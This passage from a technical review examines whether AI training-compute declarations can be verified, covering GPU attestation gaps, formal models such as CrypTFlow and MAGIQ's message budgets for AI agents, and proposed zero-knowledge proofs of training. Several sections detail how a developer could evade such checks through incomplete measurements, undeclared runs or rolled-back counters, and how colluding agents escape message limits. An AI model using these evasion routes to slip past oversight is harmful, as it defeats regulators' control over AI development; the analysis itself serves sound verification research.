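The hardware also fixes some cryptographic choices for its lifetime. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if an algorithm built into the hardware becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware. A declaration regime meant to use the same chips for several years needs a plan for this possibility.

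### Same measurement, different behavior

A matching measurement is useful only if it covers everything that could change the result. NVIDIA compares measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver, neither of which identifies the training program. The virtual machine's measurement may cover that program but omit some of its settings.

Gloria Z describes incomplete measurement as perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits had emphasized the same problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design. Environment variables, command-line arguments and switches for optional features can all affect a program without changing its code. For example, a training program might read a setting that tells it whether to count the compute used for synthetic data. Two runs with different settings could then have the same measurement but declare different totals.

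NVIDIA warns customers that settings from the cluster's management software are untrusted and open to manipulation unless the customer supplies them in a protected form. It also warns that changes to storage connections can expose a workload to storage that the host controls. For a compute declaration, the designer would have to include every relevant setting in the measurement or have the measured program reject unapproved values. Tinfoil similarly commits to a configuration file at launch and has the startup program enforce it.

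A hash of the finished weights would tie a compute total to a particular model, but it needs the same care. Gloria Z points out that a badly specified hashing scheme could let two quite different models share a hash, even if the hash function is sound. For example, the scheme has to specify the order of the weights and hash the model after any change to its numerical format.

The measurement may also be accurate at launch but wrong a month later. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That suits a customer deciding whether to send a decryption key, but a training run can last for months. Someone who exploits a flaw in the operating system after startup may be able to change the training program or its settings. NVIDIA explicitly says that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities inside the virtual machine.

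A second report might not reveal the change, since a measurement of the launch state would still match. Gloria Z finds that companies offering private AI services try to make later changes harder by removing unnecessary software, such as remote login tools and package managers. A regulator could require the same for a training system, which would leave a cheater fewer flaws to exploit. However, large training systems need many software components, and engineers often have to intervene when something breaks.

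### A recent report about an old run

The nonce prevents a provider from answering today's request with last month's report. Certificates and software versions must also be current. If researchers discover a security flaw in a firmware version, even a new report from that version no longer provides assurance.

NVIDIA has several ways to deal with outdated software. Its attestation result includes a warning if a certificate is on hold and shows whether any have expired or been revoked. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says the company does not support downgrading some Hopper systems from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The regulator still has to decide how to treat a training run that began before a patch and ended after it. Gloria Z argues that deployments on the old version should count as insecure as soon as a patch exists, but a provider can't easily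 repeat two months of training.

A freshness check can also fail for innocent reasons. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service responds slowly, the nonce may expire before verification finishes. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of an attestation token. A declaration rule should therefore allow retries, so that an outage at NVIDIA is not mistaken for a refusal to cooperate.

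A nonce doesn't stop a program from putting an old total in a new report. Rewindable memory caused the same problem in the formal models. NVIDIA lists data rollback and replay as in scope, but the mechanism described in its white paper protects messages between the CPU and GPU, not a count that a training program has saved on the provider's disks.

### Everything else the provider runs

An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the provider can start others. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting to one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole" in the plan. Confidential virtual machines can't inspect one another, so monitoring one reveals nothing about the work in an unmonitored one.

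NVIDIA's restrictions narrow this gap inside a server. In multi-GPU mode, every GPU on the host must belong to the same virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, confidential mode also does not support dividing one GPU among several users. In a supported multi-GPU installation, a provider therefore couldn't reserve one of the eight GPUs for a secret run while the other seven did the declared work.

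But the provider could shut down the virtual machine, reset all eight GPUs and run an undeclared workload overnight. A GPU report from the next morning would look the same, because none of its fields describes past use. The regulator could ask for reports every few minutes, but would then have to decide how to treat every interruption, including the many that genuine hardware failures cause.

A cluster can also contain machines that never use confidential computing. NVIDIA's architecture lets customers configure some servers for confidential workloads and others for ordinary ones, which suits a company with only a few sensitive applications. But a regulator who receives perfect reports from half of a cluster still doesn't know what the other half did, and compute accounting can fail even when the unreported share is far smaller.

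### Open designs and independent signatures

Open silicon projects, one of several proposed ways to reduce the need to trust a manufacturer or developer, publish chip designs so that outsiders can examine them. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. If the security component of an AI chip had an open design, a foreign government could check how it stores keys and signs reports. The government would still have to verify that the factory had followed the design, and factories and supply chains remain hard to inspect.

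For software, the equivalent is a reproducible build. An outsider compiles the published source code with the same tools and should get a bit-for-bit identical program. The hash in an attestation then corresponds to code that someone has read. Many projects don't yet achieve this. Some instead rely on a service such as GitHub Actions to certify the build, which means a regulator must also trust the company that runs the service. AI developers also have good commercial reasons not to publish their training code. They might let inspectors read and compile it at a secure site, but the public could not repeat the check.

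A transparency log is a public record of a developer's software releases in which later changes can be detected. Users accept only releases that appear in the log, which makes it harder to give one user a special version with a backdoor. For compute declarations, the log could show that the attested program was the version inspectors had approved. Like a reproducible build, it would provide no evidence about work done outside that program.

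The remedy that addresses key provenance most directly is to use several independent roots of trust. In today's systems, NVIDIA signs for the GPU and Intel or AMD signs for the CPU, but each company vouches for a different part of the machine, so the result depends on both. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 2%. If both independently vouched for the same facts instead, a false report would require both to fail, which has a 0.01% chance.

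Current hardware provides the first arrangement, as the 2025 attack on the CPUs showed. All three companies are also headquartered in the United States, so their failures might not be independent if the US government pressured them. Vera Rubin will concentrate trust further, because NVIDIA makes both its CPUs and its GPUs. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys, and deriving each chip's identity from its physical variations so that the manufacturer doesn't have to generate the keys. NVIDIA's attestation chain currently uses neither idea.

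### Dishonest companies and determined states

In the commercial case, the customer inside the virtual machine wants the protection to work. A developer who sends valuable weights to a cloud company has good reason to measure the software properly, reject outdated firmware and keep its keys secret. The suspected cheater is the cloud company operating the servers, which would risk lawsuits and the loss of its other customers if it opened them up to steal a customer's model.

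A developer that declares its training compute can be on both sides of this arrangement. If it owns its data center, it writes the training program, operates the servers and reports the total. It might prefer an incomplete measurement, and the virtual machine would have no separate user to object. Even if the developer rents its chips, both it and the cloud provider may gain from a low figure. The regulator would therefore have to review the software and choose the nonces itself, or appoint someone else to do so.

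The existing product could still provide useful evidence for domestic rules, because a regulator that can inspect the premises and fine the company doesn't need hardware that resists every attack. Signed reports would help identify the chips and check the declared configuration, and a company that forged them would be committing fraud rather than making a careless estimate. Inspectors could also compare the reports with billing records and interview the engineers who ran the job.

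A treaty has to account for a state that owns the building, can spend months taking its chips apart, may be able to pressure the manufacturer, and has intelligence agencies that can work on the problem in secret. According to Ansari, the gap between commercial attestation and the assurance needed against such a state is substantial but narrowing. The companion paper *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern the use of finished models and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys those models.

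Ansari suggests that tampering with governance hardware should leave evidence, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than be impossible. Tamper-evident hardware would be easier to build, but a treaty would have to give inspectors regular access to the chips and enough information to recognize an untouched one.

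## Ideal functionalities already written for machine learning and AI agents

Cryptographers have written ideal functionalities for hardware that signs a neural network's results and for AI agents that must stay within a message limit. Neither was meant for training compute, but a compute declaration similarly needs a trustworthy signature on a number and an upper limit that a dishonest party cannot exceed.

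### Signatures without secrecy

*CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Gupta et al., 2019) presents a system that lets several parties run a neural network without showing one another their data. For example, a hospital with a scan and a company with a diagnostic model could obtain a diagnosis without revealing the scan or the model to each other. The system uses secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that reveal only the final result. Fast MPC protocols often assume that everyone follows the instructions, but CrypTFlow removes this assumption by having each party's hardware sign its messages.

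The paper models the hardware as an ideal functionality called F_attest. Each copy serves one party P and has its own secret signing key sk. It accepts two commands:

1. On (Commit, g) from P, F_attest records the program g, creates an empty state and returns the token Sign(sk, H(g)), where H is a hash function. It ignores any later Commit message.
2. On (Compute, w) from P, F_attest picks random numbers r and runs g on the input w, r, the saved state and ctr, a counter that numbers the calls. It returns the output y, the counter, the new state and the signature Sign(sk, y‖ctr), where ‖ joins two strings.

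The state that P receives includes r, so F_attest hides nothing from the machine's owner. P could have computed y without the hardware, which contributes only honest randomness and a signature. This is essentially the transparent enclave described earlier. Kumar and colleagues contrast it with previous work that combined MPC with trusted hardware, where the hardware also had to keep data secret.

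Unlike G_att, F_attest has a separate key for each party, so the simulator can generate all the keys itself, and the proof avoids the problems that Pass and colleagues found with a manufacturer's shared key. The implementation on Intel's SGX doesn't fully avoid them. Each enclave generates its own key pair, but the other parties trust it only because Intel's attestation service has signed the token, and Intel uses its signing key for many applications.

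### From passive to active attackers

CrypTFlow uses F_attest to strengthen an existing MPC protocol:

1. Each party commits its copy of F_attest to the same program, which contains the MPC protocol and some extra checks. The parties exchange tokens and stop if any token is for a different program.
2. Each party enters its input. The program stores it, so the party cannot switch to another input later.
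3. Before producing a message, the program checks the record of earlier messages. F_attest supplies the random numbers and signs the message together with its counter.
4. The recipient gives the message to its own copy of F_attest, where the program checks the signature. If the check fails, the recipient stops.

The theorem states that if the original protocol is secure against passive attackers, the new one is secure against active attackers in the F_attest-hybrid model. The new protocol tolerates as many corrupt parties as the original. The paper gives a proof sketch in the "standard simulation paradigm", a family of definitions broader than UC, so citing the theorem as a UC result would require further work.

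The ideal functionality for the whole computation collects everyone's inputs and computes the result. It gives the result to the attacker first and lets the attacker decide who else receives it, so the protocol isn't fair. It also doesn't check whether the inputs are true.

Using SGX to protect against active attackers increased the running time by between 25% and a factor of three. Classifying an image with ResNet-50, a standard vision network, took about 30 seconds with the passive protocol and under two minutes with the active one. The largest network that Kumar and colleagues ran had 65 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and they did not train it. A developer that trains on its own chips and data wouldn't need MPC but could use a signature of the kind F_attest provides.

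That signature would cover an output and its call number. As with G_att, any FLOP total would have to come from the program. The counter helps show whether outputs are missing. A regulator who holds outputs 1 to 600 knows the sequence has no gaps, but can't tell whether there was a 601st.

F_attest rejects a second program, but this does not guarantee that P ran nothing else, because the restriction applies only to one copy of F_attest. As with G_att, the owner can start other enclaves or work outside them.

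Kumar and colleagues call their trust assumption minimal, but it requires a signing key that the attacker can't obtain. The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD systems extracted such keys.

### A message budget for AI agents

An upper limit is harder to specify than a signed result. Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, tackle one for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and may contact other agents along the way. In MAGIQ, users own agents and register them with a central Provider. Each user sets four kinds of policy for an agent:

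- which agents it may contact, and which may contact it
- how many sessions it may take part in
- how many messages it may send in a session
- how long it may remain active on a task.

The message limit relies on a hash chain. An agent starts with a secret value s₀ and computes s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and so on up to sₙ. Its owner signs sₙ and the length n. The agent reveals sₙ₋₁ with its first message, sₙ₋₂ with its second, and so on. The recipient checks that each value hashes to the previous one. After n messages the agent has no values left, and it can't extend the chain because its owner signed the end point. MAGIQ also puts the session and the other agent's identity into each hash, so that a corrupt agent can't use the same chain twice.

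Suppose an agent that coordinates several others has a total budget of 100 messages. It can create five chains of 20, and its owner can sign one Merkle root for all five. Each of the other agents then checks its own chain without needing to know what the coordinator sent elsewhere.

Avizheh and colleagues specify the system with four ideal functionalities:

- F_Reg registers users and agents and stores each agent's contact policy.
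- F_A-auth checks that two agents may talk to each other and counts the sessions they have used.
- F_Ases runs a session between two agents and enforces their message and time limits. If one owner allows 20 messages and the other allows 10, the limit is 10.
- F_Cses does the same for a coordinating agent and enforces its total budget.

F_Ases also runs the agents' code itself. When both agents are honest, the simulator doesn't know their task, which determines the number of messages, so the functionality runs it and leaks details such as message lengths and execution times. Otherwise the environment could tell the real and ideal worlds apart by their timing. A specification for compute declarations could have a similar problem, since people outside a data center may be able to see roughly how long a training run lasts.

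### What the MAGIQ theorem assumes

The main theorem is that MAGIQ UC-realises all four functionalities in the (F_scs, F_CA, G_clk, G_h)-hybrid model, which provides a secure communication channel, a certificate authority, a global clock and a global random oracle. The theorem also requires that nobody can forge the system's signatures. The attacker may have a quantum computer, but must choose which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts.

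Avizheh and colleagues make some assumptions that don't appear in that list. They trust the users and assume that trusted hardware protects the software that signs on the users' behalf. They describe the Provider as honest but curious, then treat it as honest in the proof and don't model what it learns. They also leave some of the detailed comparisons between the two worlds to a fuller version of the paper.

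The simulator sometimes chooses the random oracle's answers, which G_h permits under certain conditions. Nobody can choose the outputs of a real hash function such as SHA-256. Cryptographers often accept this idealisation, but it is an example of the problem Badertscher and colleagues studied, in which a proof relies on a power that the real replacement doesn't offer.

The theorem also covers a weaker form of accountability than the paper describes. Avizheh and colleagues want anyone to be able to verify which agent sent a message, but in F_Ases, accountability means identifying a corrupt agent whose behavior makes the session abort. After the opening exchange, the agents authenticate messages with a key they both know, so a recipient could produce a valid tag for a message it wrote itself. The hash values are better evidence for outsiders because a recipient can't compute the next one, but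 they show only that the sender released at least a certain number of values, not the content of its messages.

In tests with two agents, the protocol added 0.176 seconds to tasks that took current language models between 7 and 31 seconds. Registering a user or an agent took longer, about 36 seconds.

### Why a message limit is easier than a compute limit

MAGIQ counts messages, sessions and time, none of which measures computation. One message could ask another agent to begin a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and use up only one unit of the budget. The time limit doesn't solve this, because it applies to an agent's activity in the system, not to every process the agent might have started elsewhere.

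Still, MAGIQ shows that an ideal functionality can include a maximum. F_Ases stops a session when the budget runs out, and a dishonest agent can't get around the limit by hiding its earlier messages. The limit holds because the other agent is honest and refuses any message that lacks a valid hash value. If both agents are corrupt, MAGIQ offers no guarantee, and they can exchange as many messages as they like.

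A provider that trains a model on its own cluster is much like two corrupt agents. It gives the instructions and owns the machines that carry them out, so no step needs an honest party's acceptance. A regulator may receive a report at the end, but rejecting it wouldn't undo the training. Replacing messages with FLOP is therefore not enough to make the MAGIQ theorem apply to compute declarations.

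Even for messages, the limit covers only part of what agents can do. The functionality for coordinating agents models a single step of delegation, so if the coordinator contacts a second agent and that agent asks a third for help, the analysis doesn't include the third agent's work. Avizheh and colleagues left out further delegation because it would have made the model very complex. Compute declarations have a similar gap when a developer buys synthetic data or a pretrained model from another company.

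### Audits built from attested programs

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to audit a model without either the model provider or the auditor having to give the other its private material. They load the model, test code and data into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs the tests and publishes an attested result.

*Cove*, a framework from 2026, aims to make such audits easier to build. According to its abstract, existing work creates a custom protocol for each kind of audit and has to establish trust again whenever the parties or their materials change. Cove instead provides reusable attested computations that developers and auditors can connect into multi-stage workflows. It describes three applications of increasing complexity: inference with attested evidence of a model's capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and two-party capability checks. The prototype uses Intel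 TDX and demonstrates the benchmark workflow.

"Composition" here means connecting programs so that one can use another's attested result. In UC, it means that a security proof still holds when a real protocol replaces an ideal functionality. A workflow can have the first property without the second. The *Cove* abstract reports a working implementation but no ideal functionality or security theorem, so it gives no basis for calling the workflows UC-secure. Judging from the abstract, the guarantees rest on an informal argument about the hardware and the code.

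Cove's signed evidence comes from attested programs, and its applications concern what a model can do. A benchmark result doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model. Someone could presumably add a stage that reports a FLOP total, but connecting the declared stages wouldn't rule out an undeclared one.

A formal proof wouldn't settle every question about an audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that cryptographic certificates for models can rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

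### The search for a compute functionality

A brief search of research papers in late 2026 found no ideal functionality for compute declarations, either one that takes a training run and returns its FLOP total or one that guarantees the declaration covers the company's other runs. The search could have missed relevant papers, including ones that use different terms.

The closest match came from Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*. They give a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. The prover publishes commitments to a dataset D and a model M, then proves that it knows their contents and that

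M = TrainXGB(D),

where TrainXGB is the public training procedure. The paper defines security using an ideal functionality for committing to data and proving statements about it. A simulation-based specification can therefore already express that a particular model is the correct result of training on particular data.

The statement contains no operation count. The number of data points and the number and depth of the trees are public, so a verifier could estimate the operations in one ordinary training run, much as one can for language models with the 6PD formula. But the proof only establishes a relationship between D and M. It doesn't show everything the prover's computers did, so a developer that trained a hundred models and kept one could give the same proof as a developer that trained only one.

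Other definitions of verified training don't use an ideal functionality. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training by its algorithms for setup, proving and verification and the properties they must satisfy. Under its soundness condition, a cheater has only a negligible chance of passing off a model that the stated algorithm did not produce from the committed data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sets up a game between a trainer, a prover and a verifier, in which the trainer may collude with the prover to get forged information accepted.

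These definitions all start with a training run or model that the prover has chosen to present. A functionality for coverage would also need a way to get information about work that the prover doesn't submit.

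## A proposal to prove training runs in zero knowledge

None of these proofs of training includes an operation count. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that would. A developer would publish hashes of its work while training a large language model, then prove to an auditor that randomly chosen parts of the run were correct. The auditor could also check the run's total FLOP against a limit the developer had declared in advance, without seeing the weights, data or architecture. Nobody has built the complete system, and the paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

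The design covers pre-training for dense models but not yet mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), reinforcement learning after pre-training, or runs that span several data centers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on the first two, so even a finished version of the base design would miss a growing share of training.

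### Commitments before and during the run

Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. This lists the model's layers, the size of each matrix multiplication, the number format, the order of additions, the way GPUs exchange data, and the random seeds that determine the batches. The developer then publishes

h = H(H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(W₀)),

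where H is a hash function, R gives a Merkle root and W₀ is the initial weights. The auditor sees only h, but a later proof can show that a particular training example or weight belongs to what the developer committed to.

At every training step, the GPUs compute a Merkle root for each of six tables of intermediate results in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so this would produce 756 roots per step. The developer publishes them in a hash chain, in which each link depends on all the earlier ones.

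The auditor must keep secret which steps of the run it will check until the record is fixed, because a developer who knew could carry out those steps properly and cheat on the rest. Before training starts, the auditor commits to a random seed that determines which steps it will check. When the run ends, it signs the last link of the chain, which fixes the record, and only then reveals the seed.

### Proving a step without repeating it in the proof

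The proofs use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Training a model inside a zkVM would be far too slow, so the developer repeats a challenged step on ordinary GPUs and gives the intermediate results to a small public program that checks them inside the zkVM.

Most of the checking concerns matrix multiplications, C = AB. Each entry of C comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the products. For each entry the auditor picks, the program does the following:

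1. It checks that the row and column match the Merkle roots the developer published.
2. It recomputes the entry with the same rounding and order of additions as the GPU.
3. It checks the result against the published root for C.

In one multiplication from the paper's Llama example, C has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 33.6 million. Checking 4,605 of them reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300.

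The developer gives the first such proof, called the genesis proof, before the main run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that one full training step on them, starting from W₀, followed the specification. The developer can't prepare the answer in advance because the auditor chooses the examples after seeing h. This proof shows that the developer can run the committed procedure, but not how long the developer went on to run it.

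The auditor can then challenge any step of the main run. The proofs must show that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the weights after a step follow from the earlier weights and the gradients (the adjustments that training calculates). If the auditor checked everything, the proofs would connect W₀ to the finished model.

To answer a challenge about a training step, the developer needs the weights from that step. One copy of the weights for a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 GB, and the paper's cost estimate assumes that the developer keeps only the latest 100 copies, or 81 TB. Keeping every copy from a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead recover old weights by exactly replaying parts of the run from saved checkpoints. The auditor could also check the run in short windows, before the developer deletes the old copies, but Peigné-Lefebvre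 and colleagues say that their security bound does not apply to this version.

### The running FLOP counter

The developer can also commit to a maximum total, F_max, before training. Each step proof then calculates

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(specification, t)

and checks that F(t) ≤ F_max. Suppose each step uses 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the declared maximum is 4 × 10²⁵. After 100,000 steps, the counter stands at 3.8 × 10²⁵. It would pass the maximum at step 105,264, and no valid proof could exist for that step.

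The counter calculates each step's FLOP from the specification, much as the 6PD formula does, rather than measuring the hardware. Such a count can leave out recomputation, as the EU's legal total does, but it also leaves out the compute used to generate private training data, which the EU includes. Because the auditor challenges only some steps, most of the counter's updates never appear in a proof. With a fixed specification, the total is the FLOP per step times the number of steps, so a developer can understate it only by hiding a larger model or a longer run.

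Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how an auditor could detect each of these:

- If the real model is wider than declared, its weights won't fit the declared dimensions.
- If it has extra layers, the gradients at the last declared layer will be wrong.
- If the developer trains on extra data, some batches will contain examples that are not in the committed dataset. With α times the declared data, Q random checks detect this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a developer who doubled the data, but catching 10% extra takes 49.
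- If there are extra steps, a device monitoring the network will count more exchanges between machines than the declared steps require.

They estimate that an audit limited to these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

### What 4,605 random checks can miss

If a fraction f of the entries in a table are wrong, k random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The paper's default is k = 4,605 because

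0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰,

so an auditor is almost certain to notice if at least 1% of the entries are wrong. The same number of checks is much less effective against smaller deviations, as the formula shows for a table of 33.6 million entries:

| Share of entries wrong | Number wrong | Chance that all 4,605 checks miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3,360 | 63% |
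| One entry | 1 | 99.99% |

The auditor would need 46,052 checks to get back to 10⁻²⁰ when 0.1% of entries are wrong. A wrong entry also changes every later result that depends on it, but this doesn't help the auditor, because those later calculations are correct for their inputs.

Small deviations probably matter little for a compute total, because a developer can't hide a tenth of its FLOP by changing one number in ten thousand. They could matter more for claims about what a model learned. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their security argument below 1% as "not a hard theorem", and leave open how small a deviation a cheater could exploit.

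Hardware faults make small errors harder to interpret. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and the paper estimates roughly 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. Because a fault could make an honest developer fail a check, a dishonest developer could blame one for a deliberate change.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also applies to only one table in a step the auditor has already chosen. The guarantee for a whole run is much weaker. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, it misses all the bad ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is wrong, the same 1,000-step sample has a 1% chance of including it.

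### The security definitions in Appendix G

Appendix G of the paper treats verification as a proof about an NP relation, which is an efficiently checkable rule for whether private evidence supports a public statement. The public statement contains the commitments, the number of steps and the auditor's signature, and the private evidence contains the specification, data, weights, intermediate results and network traffic.

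The appendix defines two relations. R_train holds if every step, operation and layer boundary in the run is correct. R_spot requires this only for the steps, layers and entries that the auditor sampled. The proofs establish R_spot, and R_train follows only if the sampling didn't miss a deviation. Neither definition includes the FLOP counter or its maximum, so a formal guarantee about compute would need a further argument.

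The paper sketches proofs of four properties:

- Completeness: an honest developer passes except with negligible probability, provided its hardware can reproduce every bit.
- Soundness: if R_train is false, a cheating developer with limited computing power passes with at most a stated probability. This bound adds the chances of breaking a commitment, escaping the sampling, forging a proof and predicting the auditor's seed, plus two smaller cryptographic terms. In the paper's example, the chance of sampling no bad steps, 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, dominates.
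- Knowledge soundness: given a developer that passes, an algorithm could extract private evidence that satisfies R_spot, apart from stated losses.
- Auxiliary-input computational zero knowledge: whatever the auditor already knows, a simulator can produce transcripts that the auditor can't efficiently distinguish from real proofs.

A UC specification would instead describe one ideal functionality that receives the developer's run and tells the auditor the result. The paper has no such functionality and no environment. Its simulator is used only to prove zero knowledge, and it imitates the proofs one after another within a single audit. A UC simulator would also have to handle a corrupt developer while the environment ran other protocols. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they do not claim security under general concurrent composition or in GUC, the 2007 version of UC for global setup. Their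 analysis therefore doesn't cover two governments auditing the same developer at once, or an auditor who uses one signing key for many audits.

The appendix lists what the auditor learns, including the length of training, the commitments, the sizes of the proofs, and whether the run passed. A UC specification could use this list, because its ideal functionality would have to leak the same information. The functionality would also have to let some false runs pass. If it rejected all of them, an environment could tell it apart from the real protocol with a probability of around 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the example above, and longer cryptographic keys would not make that probability negligible.

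### When is a training step correct?

R_train requires each step to match the specification bit for bit. This is difficult because computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

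GPUs split long sums among many parallel threads, and programmers usually can't control the order in which these finish. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same program can give different results when run twice on identical hardware. A correct run can therefore have more than one acceptable result, and the specification must define which results are acceptable.

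Most proof systems for machine learning avoid the problem by rounding numbers in advance and using exact integer arithmetic. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the output of language models, requires the company serving the model to run a precisely defined integer function. Such a proof is exact, but it applies to a different calculation from the one GPUs normally perform in training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the floating-point arithmetic and fix the order of operations instead. This has drawbacks for the proof as well as on the GPU. With exact arithmetic, a verifier can check C = AB quickly by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Floating-point rounding makes the two sides differ, so the test would reject correct results. The design therefore relies on sampling individual entries. Different types of GPU also add numbers in different orders, so each type currently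 needs its own version of the check.

Another option is to accept answers that are close enough. Bitan and colleagues do this for the sum-check protocol, a component of many proof systems that verifies a sum of 2ᵛ terms in v short rounds. Their version checks for equality within a tolerance δ in each round, instead of exact equality. A cheating prover might try to shrink a large initial error Δ a little at a time until it falls within the tolerance, but Bitan and colleagues prove that this is unlikely to work if Δ is much larger than δ.

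*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from single sums to circuits with many layers of additions and multiplications. Let y be the claimed output and C(x) the exact one. An honest prover always passes if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, and any prover probably fails if |y − C(x)| > Δ. Neither outcome is guaranteed for errors between Δ₀ and Δ. The paper also gives a zero-knowledge version.

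Such a proof could be enough for a compute declaration, since a regulator doesn't need the last bits of a gradient to be exact. But the precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, which could be a problem for deep networks that train with 16-bit numbers. Training also uses operations such as square roots and exponentials, which would first need to be approximated with additions and multiplications. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list approximate sum-check as a possible replacement for sampling, and estimate that a successful method could reduce the computation for the main part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

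### Estimated costs

The proposal's main economic claim is that verification would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of ordinary training.

Only part of the new figure comes from measurement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s and found that fixing the order of operations slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, with larger slowdowns for longer texts. They did not measure the full slowdown when GPUs in a server share individual matrix multiplications, as they often do in large runs. The settings that made this sharing reproducible reduced communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The figure for hashing, 0.5% to 1.5%, depends on better software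 than they have now.

The time needed to generate the proofs is also an estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the specialized circuits they propose would need about 90 constraints (the equations that a proof must satisfy) for each multiplication and addition. Melissaris and colleagues report that an earlier method for proving exact floating-point arithmetic needed hundreds to thousands per operation. If the proposed circuits needed 900, the proofs would take about ten times as long.

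The comparison with 5 × 10⁵ is also less dramatic than it looks, because the proposal saves most of the cost by checking very little. By the proposal's estimate, proving one full step, even with sampled entries, would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Doing this for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The 2% to 10% figure instead includes $326,000 for ten full-step proofs and about 10,600 narrower ones. Fully proving the 1,000 sampled steps in the security calculation would cost about $14 million, more than the whole estimated overhead.

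Even the estimate for a full step is based on a batch of only 2,048 tokens. A run that processed 15.6 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps would average 156 million tokens per step, or about 76,000 batches of that size. The auditor would have to sample among these batches too, or the proof would require considerably more computation.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest part of their plan. In one place they incorrectly say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proves gradient descent on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves cite other work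 on proofs of full training for image networks with tens of millions of parameters.

Elsewhere the paper claims more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full large language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen doesn't contradict this, because VGG-11 isn't a language model and Kaizen encodes rounded values as exact numbers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs rather than how it was trained, although its title refers to a "proof of training" for large language models. The developer first commits to the model. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This involves one forward pass and no backpropagation. Like a benchmark result, the proof does not show how much compute produced the model.

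Proofs of fine-tuning come closer, since they include the backward pass. They usually cover low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one such system, VeriLoRA, takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to run it. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the system has to process the layers one at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of individual steps into one proof for the whole run.

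| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training of an image network | 10 million | 22 minutes per iteration |
| VeriLoRA | Low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Low-rank fine-tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | One forward pass of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
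| zkLLMPoT | One forward pass of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

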